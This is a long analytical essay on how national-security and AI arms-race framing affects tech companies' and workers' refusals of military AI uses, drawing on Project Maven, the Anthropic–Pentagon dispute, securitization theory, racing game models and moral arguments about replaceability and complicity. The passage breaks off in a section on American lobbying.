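# How security and arms-race framing shapes AI deployment and the refusal of military uses

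## What it means to frame AI as a security race

Governments and technology companies often describe AI as a matter of national security, and in particular as a race between the United States and China. The companies that build general-purpose AI models also sell them to armed forces, and some of their managers and employees have refused particular military uses. Critics of the security framing argue that it distracts from the ethics of those uses and makes them harder to refuse. Defenders reply that the rivalry is real and that an ethical judgement that ignores it is incomplete.

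An early dispute concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to sort surveillance video from drones. Google worked on it under contract. In April 2018 about 3,100 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel this work, and the number of signatories later grew to about 4,000. They objected on grounds of harm and responsibility, writing that Google "should not be in the business of war" and "cannot outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* reproduces the text.

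After Google announced that it would let its Pentagon contract for AI video analysis lapse, Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, criticized the decision at a conference in Washington in late June. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reports that he conceded the analysis "might end up with us taking a shot", but said that it might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians. He also objected that Google had opened an AI centre in Beijing. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) quotes him as saying that whatever went on there was "going to be used by the military". This argument turned the dispute over the contract into a question of which country's army Google was helping.

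Work's reply still contained an ethical argument, since lives saved count morally as much as lives taken. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher at the same conference, responded to it as an ethical argument, objecting that counting lives saved hides a technology's later effects. Only the remarks about Beijing, and those of another speaker who feared arriving at "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon", rested on what a rival might do. Security and ethical arguments overlap, which makes it harder to show that one has displaced the other.

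### Frames

A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some considerations look relevant and others secondary. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a standard reference in communication research, lists four functions of frames: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. The two sides of the Maven dispute differ on all four.

| | The employees' letter | Work's reply |
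|---|---|---|
| Problem | Google's technology may help to kill people | American and allied lives go unprotected |
| Cause | Google's decision to take the contract | Google's withdrawal, while its Beijing centre helps China's army |
| Moral judgement | Google answers for what its technology does | The employees created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves |
| Remedy | Cancel, and promise never to build warfare technology | Keep working with the Pentagon |

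A frame can change people's judgement without saying anything false. Entman cites survey research in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Frames also work by leaving things out. By Entman's account, American political leaders before the 1991 Gulf War debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and journalists did not treat negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as newsworthy because no leading politician was proposing it. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, since readers bring their own beliefs and some reject the frame.

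### Securitization

Framing theory has little to say about what a government may do once its frame prevails. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde took up that question in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. Securitization is their name for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. They borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea that some utterances are actions: a person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. In the same way, an official who calls something a threat to survival may change what others will let the government do. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps:

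- A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a business leader, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence.
- That valuable thing, the "referent object", is usually the state, though it can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem.
- An audience accepts the claim. It may consist of voters, or only of other officials and members of an elite.
- The government then takes emergency measures that the ordinary rules would not have allowed.

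Without the audience's acceptance there is only an attempt, which the theory calls a "securitizing move".

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has most of these parts: a speaker, a country under threat and an unusual measure. Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the government's position on a podcast. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond. The Pentagon had by then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national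 security, under a rule meant for foreign adversaries.

The audience is harder to identify, a known weakness of the theory. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds the original criteria for acceptance vague and distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without public support. Military AI could likewise receive a formal mandate without public support. If the audience that matters is a procurement office or a congressional committee, a poll showing that the public is unpersuaded would not prove that securitization had failed.

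Later scholars doubted that dramatic speech was always necessary. In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) contrasts the Copenhagen School's "logic of exception" with a "logic of routine", associated mainly with Didier Bigo, in which officials and security professionals make an issue a security matter through everyday decisions and habits. Bourbeau thinks the two logics work together. A speech may start the process and administrative practice then entrench it, or the practice may come first and a speech justify it later.

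Michael's account of the negotiations fits the routine version rather well. He put scenarios to Anthropic one at a time, including the missile scenario, and says the company offered an exception for each. He decided exceptions would not work because he could not predict the military's uses of AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then began to insist on an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's own limits. One of the scenarios involved China, but Michael's objection to exceptions is a contracting official's and would hold without China.

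Not all security language concerns a rival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Some named adversaries and called for urgent action. Others, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, treated AI as a source of risks for regulators to manage, and two used security language in neither sense. The researchers chose this small sample by hand and submitted the article before Donald Trump's second term began. Still, a study that counts every use of "security" as race talk will overstate how common the race frame is.

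### Races, infrastructure and the security dilemma

Speakers often combine two frames that support different conclusions. The race frame presents AI as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses, so anything that slows the home side, including refusing military uses, helps the rival. The infrastructure frame presents AI models, chips and data centres as assets on which national security depends. The worry in this frame is that a supplier might withdraw, regardless of how close behind the rival is.

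Michael used both frames. He spoke of competing with China in autonomous drones, and said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". The military did depend on Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in March that American forces were still using Anthropic's technology to help identify targets in the war with Iran, although President Trump had ordered the government to stop using it and given the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Dependence like that would make a refusal disruptive even if China had no AI industry. It is also possible to accept one frame and reject the other. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, rejects the arms-race metaphor for AI but in the same essay urges countries to address weak points in their AI infrastructure.

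Strictly speaking, an arms race is a competition in weapons and armed forces in which each state builds in response to the other. Most competition in AI is broader than that. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, though they agree that it could include an arms race in military applications. In a 2025 article summarized by their research group, PEASEC, Stefka Schmid and colleagues propose "innovation race" as a middle term for a competition in which states mix economic and security interests with a wish for status and leave opportunities for cooperation unused. Whether or not "race" is accurate, applying it to AI broadly can make a company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons look like a step back from the whole technology, even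 though the company has withdrawn from only one military application.

The security dilemma, which John Herz classically described in 1950, is a reason to expect rivalry whatever language officials use. When one state acts to make itself safer, other states cannot tell whether the action is defensive or offensive, so they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. AI may worsen the problem because a rival can hardly tell civilian from military work. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) calls this low "distinguishability" and uses it to explain the race. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of an American consumer chatbot made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind and about the security of their own regime. Similarly, on the American side, Work read a Google laboratory in Beijing as an asset of the Chinese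 army. If the dilemma is strong, the race frame partly describes a real predicament, and officials who use it need not be trying to silence anyone.

### Three kinds of refusal

Refusal means declining a military use of AI, and most refusals are partial. A company rule applies to all customers and usually appears in a set of published principles or in a usage policy, which states what customers may not do with an AI company's models. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google pledged after Maven not to develop AI for weapons, then removed the pledge in February 2025. Outsiders can date such changes precisely, but they cannot see how strictly a company enforced the rule while it lasted.

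A contract limit binds one customer. Anthropic's two exceptions were contract limits, and the company also built them into the model as technical safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A limit can be weaker than it sounds. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts cited by Nolan say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Such wording expresses a preference, so it is weak evidence that a company has refused these uses.

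Worker refusal covers petitions, protests and resignations. It can produce a company rule, as it did at Google in 2018, but it doesn't always. In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports, but the company went ahead with the work.

### The claim under test

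The claim that framing weakens refusal depends on four things being true: the race or infrastructure frame spreads, it changes which reasons count when people decide about military AI, that change makes refusing harder, and the change lasts after the circumstances that produced it have passed. If one of these is false, refusal might still have become harder, but something other than the frame would have to explain it.

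The spread of the security framing is the easiest link to document, because researchers can count how often officials and companies invoke China or national security from year to year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the major AI companies thoroughly adopted the national security framing in their submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, says that race rhetoric is growing in influence and is used to oppose calls for slower development and stronger regulation. The case that the framing has spread would be weaker if the count stayed flat over the years, or if it rose mostly because of talk about accidents and misuse.

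The cleanest way to test whether the frame changes which reasons people count is an experiment that describes the same contract to two groups and mentions a foreign rival to only one. In documents, the evidence would be a manager or official who stops answering ethical objections because they no longer seem relevant to the decision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that security framing does this to regulation, by turning choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". A clear counterexample is *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive begins by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries", and then refuses two uses. He argues against autonomous weapons partly on security grounds, because unreliable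 systems would endanger American troops. So an ethical limit can survive inside the frame, though it may have to be restated in security terms.

Google drew criticism when it left Maven in 2018, while Anthropic had its defence work cut off when it held to its limits in 2026. The harsher response in the later case fits the claim that framing AI as a security race increases the penalty for refusing military uses. Properly supporting that claim would require evidence that the people who imposed the penalty did so because of the rivalry, or that companies gave in because they accepted some version of the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing is pointless or harmful when another supplier or a rival state will do the same work. Michael also told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would not let companies that supply the technology determine its rules for operation. That argument is about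 who has authority over the armed forces, and a government with no rivals could make it.

Persistence takes the longest to observe. Contract terms that outlast an election, the end of a war or an improvement in relations with China would support it. A company restoring a rule it had dropped would count against it, and Google has already reversed its position more than once since 2018. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the new contracts would make terms much harder to tighten later. Bourbeau's account of lock-in makes that somewhat plausible, but it is a forecast by an opponent of the deal.

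Four other developments could have weakened refusal over the same years, whatever anyone said about a race:

- Money. Breaking Defense reported in 2018 that bureaucracy and thin margins, more than ethics, kept technology companies away from the Pentagon; the founder of one data company said that only two of the top 100 AI companies did business with it. Refusing costs little when the contract is not worth much. Money also affects workers: a former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced staff influence, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists where people used to organize.
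- Changes of government. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began to question contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration.
- Real wars. Amodei calls the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", and the dispute over Claude ran into the war with Iran.
- More useful models. Maven sorted video. By 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, so it had more to lose from a supplier's refusal.

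Timing and comparisons between countries can separate some of these explanations. If money is the cause, refusal should weaken wherever contracts grow, including in countries whose leaders seldom speak of a race. If a change of government is the cause, the shift should be sudden and date from that change, whereas if the cause is more useful models, it should be gradual and track what the models can do. The effect of a war is harder to separate from that of security framing, because a war makes military AI more urgent and also makes people more receptive to the framing. Wanting military work can also lead to the framing, since a company that already wants defence contracts has good reason to start talking about China.

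## Theory: why rivalry could weaken refusal, and whether it should

Rivalry could make refusal harder even if nobody changed their mind about the ethics of military AI, because what a company or state loses by refusing depends on what its competitors do. Economists and AI researchers have modelled a similar problem, the temptation to skip safety precautions in order to finish first. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether "someone else will do it" is a good excuse.

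### Racing to the precipice

The standard starting point is a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Five quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum.
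- *µ* is that maximum. When it is high, skill decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers its speed by one unit, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI. At zero enmity (*e* = 0) a team does not care who wins, and at full enmity (*e* = 1) a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

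Suppose team A leads team B by 0.2 in capability, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B's expected payoff from letting A win is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B can instead beat A's score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. B would rather do that, so A has to lower its safety to 0.4, where B expects 0.2 from letting A win and no more than 0.2 from undercutting. A then wins the race, but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

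In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If enmity in the example increases to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, A can take every precaution and still win.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. With *µ* set to 1, the paper's formulas give these values:

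| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases risk. Adding teams usually does too, though Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. To their surprise, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to take more risk.

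This leaves all the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for the average payoff. When *µ* is 1, two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities can each expect a payoff of about 0.17. If both had chosen total safety, each would have won half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

Race rhetoric describes two of these quantities. An official who says that a rival's victory would be a national catastrophe is saying that *e* is high, and one who says that the rival is only months behind is saying that the lead is small. If both teams in the example came to believe that the lead was 0.1 instead of 0.2, the leader's safety would halve, even if neither team cared any less about disasters. The model thus offers a specific mechanism by which framing could weaken restraint, but it does not establish that speeches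 change anyone's *e*. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as given, and suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, there is one round, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and no government or treaty constrains them. More importantly here, it describes safety precautions, not refusals. A precaution lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the racer along with everyone else, whereas refusing to supply autonomous weapons mostly protects other people and need not slow a company's research at all. The model applies to refusal only where refusing sets a racer back, for instance through lost revenue or an army that falls behind.

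### Falling behind, and stopping together

Later models have reached less uniform conclusions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that learn about a risky technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the model as combining the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races. As in the older model, losing to a hostile rival is bad but a shared disaster is worse.

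Here the danger depends on who is behind and by how much. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids cutting corners unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. The leader therefore can't tell how careful to be just from knowing that a rival is close behind. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because states respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it. Greater safety could also undermine a refusal based on unreliability. A company that objects to autonomous weapons because they make mistakes should expect more pressure to supply them as the mistakes become rarer.

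Some behavioural evidence supports the point about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These participants really were behind, in a game with clear rules, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when somebody merely tells a manager that the country is in a race.

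Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask instead when competitors could stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and as long as either continues, there is some risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. If the risk is low compared with the gains, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

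In this second situation, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm sees the other stop and on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh assume each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would rather have stopped. They note that the model may also fit the United States and China. If so, officials who portray the other country as a rival that will never stop could help to create the race they describe. The models can't be used to determine whether that portrayal is accurate, but if it is, stopping alone achieves little.

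Researchers are still studying how much of this comes from rivalry itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism, and divides the obstacle to slowing down into impatience, the harm a racer imposes on others, and the contest itself. Of these, only the contest would grow with talk of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative looked like falling behind a rival.

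### How likely is a substitute?

Race models explain little about an ordinary refusal, in which one company turns down one contract and the customer looks for another supplier. A small calculation with invented numbers can help illustrate this case.

Suppose a firm refuses a military use, and *k* other suppliers could do the work, each independently agreeing with probability *q*. The use is blocked only if all *k* decline, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. So it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

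| Chance that each supplier agrees | One alternative | Two alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 34% |

If each of four alternative suppliers has a 50% chance of accepting the work (*q* = 0.5), one firm's refusal blocks the use about 6% of the time, and a manager who calls refusing pointless is nearly right. If refusal spreads and *q* falls to 0.1, the same refusal blocks the use about 66% of the time. Whether "someone else will do it" is true therefore depends partly on how many suppliers believe it, because a supplier who thinks the use is inevitable has less reason to decline. A race frame could raise *q* across an industry in this way, without changing anyone's view of the use itself.

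The weakest assumption is that suppliers decide independently. They watch each other, and a government that pressures one will probably pressure the rest. If the four suppliers always decided alike, a *q* of 0.5 would give 50%, not 94%. The refusal might also raise *q* by leaving a bigger contract for the next firm, or lower it by making refusal look respectable. *k* should count only suppliers that can do the job properly, including the government's own laboratories. There may be few of these for the most advanced models. What other suppliers did between 2018 and 2026 is a better guide to *q* than any guess.

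### The argument from replaceability

Philosophers know the problem from Bernard Williams's example of George, an unemployed chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. The example appears in Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that George's refusal "is not going to make the job or the laboratory go away", and that the job would go to a chemist without scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

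Applied to an AI company, the argument runs like this:

1. If the company refuses, another supplier will do the same work, or a rival state will build the same capability.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if the company had taken part, and perhaps worse, because the substitute is less careful.
3. Refusing costs the company money and any say in how the armed forces use its system.
4. Taking part in something harmful is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

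It follows that the company does nothing wrong by taking part, and that it ought to take part if the substitute would be worse. The first three premises are empirical, and contract records, the behaviour of other suppliers and the rival's actual programmes bear on them. The fourth is a moral claim close to the act-utilitarianism Smart defends, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong.

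The word "or" in the first premise joins two arguments that are hard to combine. If another domestic supplier will provide an equally good system, the army loses nothing and the refusal can't endanger the country. If no other supplier can replace the company, the refusal may endanger the country, but then it certainly makes a difference. A critic of refusal can combine the two arguments only in a weaker form, by saying that a substitute will come but will be later or worse. The rival state also doesn't replace the company in the way the second chemist replaces George, because it arms a different side and may well do so whatever the company decides.

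Jonathan Glover discussed the general argument in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", published in an authorised Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). He begins with the scientist who says that somebody else will do the weapons research, and points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a police state's torturer, since there will always be a candidate for those jobs too. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but Glover thinks that anyone who judges acts by their results will find it very hard to fault. Either the fourth premise is false, or the person making the excuse has left out some results.

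### Integrity and complicity

Williams rejects the fourth premise. He argues that if only outcomes count, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this doctrine negative responsibility and thinks it misses the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments central to his life, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams adds that a person who acts badly after someone else's refusal still acts on his own intentions. On this view, a supplier that takes over a declined contract is responsible for its own choice.

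The reply suits workers better than companies, because an engineer can have the kind of commitment Williams describes. A company instead has policies, which its managers can reverse, as Google's did when they dropped the pledge on weapons. The people in a company often disagree, which makes it hard to treat their integrity as the company's.

Glover is unconvinced even about individuals. What he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle comes from the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that refusers keep their own hands clean while other people are likely to suffer the consequences. He also doubts that anyone loses integrity by overriding a moral feeling. A person may recoil from animal experiments, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide that the first reaction was too strong. He says we can admire those who refuse without concluding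 that they were right to do so. This objection is serious for military AI because refusal could harm soldiers, and also civilians near a target, if the substitute's software is less accurate.

Complicity, unlike lost integrity, concerns a person's share in a wrong done to others. A getaway driver is still complicit even if the gang had a second driver waiting. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a polemical essay on Israel's use of AI in targeting, argues that individuals working within such systems make choices and therefore bear personal responsibility, even when it conflicts with professional or political duty. A reader can accept this claim about responsibility without accepting the title's claim of genocide.

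Modern military software has many suppliers, which makes each one's share of the harm look negligible. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from an ethics course, records a student's worry that showing a very small share is more than zero doesn't yet show that anyone acted wrongly. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) is closer to Glover's view. It describes teaching students that in financial modelling, no single person may be to blame for a crash but everyone involved carries some responsibility.

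Still, people can be complicit only in something wrong. The charge of complicity therefore assumes that the military use does more harm than good, which is what the two sides disputed over Project Maven. Where people disagree about that, the charge will persuade only those who already object.

### Delay, terms and example

The other replies accept that outcomes are what matter but dispute the forecast. Let *H* be the expected harm if the company takes part, *H′* the expected harm if a substitute does, and *p* the probability that a substitute appears. Refusing reduces expected harm when *p* × *H′* is less than *H*.

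In the case of four coin-tossing alternatives, *p* is 0.94. If the substitute is exactly as harmful as the company would have been, refusing cuts expected harm by 6%. If the substitute accepts looser terms and does 10% more harm, refusing raises expected harm by about 3% (0.94 × 1.1 ≈ 1.03). But if the substitute needs the first year of a five-year programme to catch up, and does no harm in that year, refusing cuts expected harm by about 25%. So when substitution is likely, modest differences in timing and terms matter more than whether a substitute exists. They matter much less when substitution is unlikely. With *p* at 0.34, the substitute would have to be nearly three times as harmful as the company before refusing raised expected harm.

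Delay is the stronger of the two considerations. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that replacing a system already in use takes time. A delay may give legislators a chance to write rules, or let engineers find faults. But it is a benefit only if the use is harmful on balance, and delaying a system that protects troops does harm.

Arguments about terms usually favour taking part. The older chemist wants George in the laboratory because George will be less zealous than the other candidate, and a cautious AI company might hope to insist on testing or human approval that a rival would not ask for. Glover objects that an individual who takes the job in order to work slowly has to deceive colleagues all the time, will find the deceit hard to confine to one part of life, and will look hypocritical when criticising others who do such work. A company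 can be open about its conditions, so it mostly avoids the problem of deceit. But if it will never walk away, the customer has no reason to concede anything, and if the customer insists on an "any lawful use" clause, the careful supplier ends up with the same terms as the careless one. The careful company might still have a good reason to take part if its model makes fewer mistakes.

It also matters whether the activity would exist anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* distinguishes modelling something people will do regardless from modelling that makes a new activity seem possible, and argues that "better to model it than not" mostly holds for the first kind. The distinction applies quite well to military AI. Software that helps analysts sort drone video they already collect may improve an existing practice. But a supplier whose model makes a new kind of autonomous weapon feasible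 has helped create the demand that another supplier would later meet.

One scientist's refusal can also affect others. Glover says that a scientist who declines on principle does a little to change the moral climate among colleagues, while one who accepts lends the work some prestige. These effects can feed on themselves, and he calls such processes spirals, comparing them to a run on a currency, where each seller weakens the confidence of the next. In the substitution example, the fall in *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 would come from a spiral of refusals. But Glover admits that nobody can say in advance where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, and that a scientist without influence, with a large family and no other job, might be right to accept.

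Williams is more sceptical. He observes that people tend to invoke such remote effects when they need them to reach the respectable answer, and that they accept much weaker evidence for them than usual. He also thinks George's example would influence nobody, because George isn't a public figure. A leading AI company is well known, so the effect deserves more weight in its case. But if the government punishes the company for refusing, other suppliers may become less willing to refuse, which would raise *q*.

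Asking a weapons scientist "what if everyone did that?" does not help the case for refusal much. The question may seem unanswerable, since a world in which all scientists declined would be better, but Glover points out that it ignores how others will actually behave. A state in a balance of terror that reasoned this way might disarm alone and be destroyed. Glover was writing about nuclear rivalry, but defenders of the race frame make much the same argument about AI.

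### The case for taking part

The argument that someone else would do military work anyway can at best excuse doing it, without giving anyone a reason to be proud of it. The better arguments for taking part start from the claim that some of this work is good and that those who can do it have a duty to others to do so.

States have a duty to protect their people from attack, which requires weapons, soldiers and suppliers. The people and businesses they protect benefit from this defence. Glover reports a principle from the philosopher David Lyons, that people have at least a provisional obligation to take part in cooperative practices from which they benefit, even when the practice would succeed without them. Lyons compares this to pushing a car uphill. Glover accepts the principle where one person's failure to push makes the others push harder. Defence looks like such a case, because soldiers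 may go into danger with worse equipment if the most capable firms stay away. The argument doesn't depend on a race, although a strong rival makes the duty more pressing.

A company with a duty to contribute to its country's defense can still refuse some of what the government asks. A conscientious objector who drives an ambulance is still contributing, and so is a company that supplies intelligence analysis but not autonomous weapons. Whether a given system adds to security is also an empirical matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures brings security, though it acknowledges the intuitive appeal of the idea that technological superiority makes a country safer. In one version of that idea, which the paper traces to a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the first country to lead in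 AI gains advantages that compound until nobody can catch up. If those advantages don't compound, or if the system is unreliable, the duty to contribute to defense may count against deploying it.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a central modern work on the ethics of war, contains a more radical argument. Walzer holds that armies must not attack civilians, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an extreme kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. His main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks it may have been defensible while Britain stood alone against Nazi Germany and had no other means of striking back. Most of the deaths came later, when there were other ways to win, and he condemns that bombing.

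People who describe AI as a struggle for survival are appealing to something like this exception. If they are right about the stakes, even a use that would normally be wrong might become permissible, and a company's objection to it would have to give way. But Walzer's conditions are very hard to meet. Technological competition that may last for decades isn't an imminent threat in his sense, however serious it is, and an exception can't be temporary if the emergency never ends. An actual attack could meet the conditions, but by then it might be too late to start building the system. That is a fair argument for preparing in advance, but it doesn't show that the exception already applies. Most military work doesn't need the exception, because ordinary self-defence is enough to justify it, so a government that appeals to national survival to obtain a use suggests that the usual justifications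 may not cover it.

The argument from democratic control applies whether or not there is an emergency. In a democracy, voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and legislatures and courts limit what those people may do. A company's managers answer to its owners, so if a supplier decides which lawful operations its software will support, it is making a decision that belongs to the public. The argument would apply equally to a supplier that wanted the army to be more aggressive than the government did, which is some reason to think it isn't just a pretext for supporting military AI.

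Defenders of refusal answer that a company can decline to sell something without taking command of the army. The government can still buy from someone else, build the system itself or ask the legislature for powers to compel the supplier, and all of these are democratic routes. Timing also matters, because a condition stated before signing leaves the government free to reject the contract, while the ability to switch a model off during an operation gives the company power over soldiers who already depend on it. If legislators can't find out about a classified use, "lawful" may mean little more than that the government's own lawyers approved it. How well democratic controls work is also an empirical question, and the answer varies by country and programme.

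A company that refuses military work takes more control from the public when the government can't easily replace it. If four other firms are willing to do the work, its refusal has almost no effect. But if no other firm can do it, the refusal may determine for years what the armed forces can do, and the democratic objection is strongest in that case.

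## Speeches, lobbying and the facts behind the word "race"

Models of rivalry show how believing in a close and hostile competitor could weaken restraint, but not who encourages that belief or what they hope to gain from it. Speeches, testimony and lobbying papers can show both. Those from 2017 onwards show the race frame spreading through American politics, though most of the people who used it were asking for something other than military AI.

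### From a Chinese plan to American lobbying

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic about a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The New Yorker later reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) One official came to see this as a sales pitch. Transformer is openly critical of the race frame, and its main funder also financed two of the think tanks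 in its story, so its account is worth comparing with original documents where these exist.

Summaries of Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony of April 2018 are harsher than his words. The hearing, recorded in the US Senate's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), followed the scandal over how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data. According to the AI Now Institute, Zuckerberg warned that consent requirements for facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. But in the longer quotation in VentureBeat, he endorsed "special consent for special features like face recognition". He used competition with China to argue for keeping the requirement light, saying that Americans must still be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

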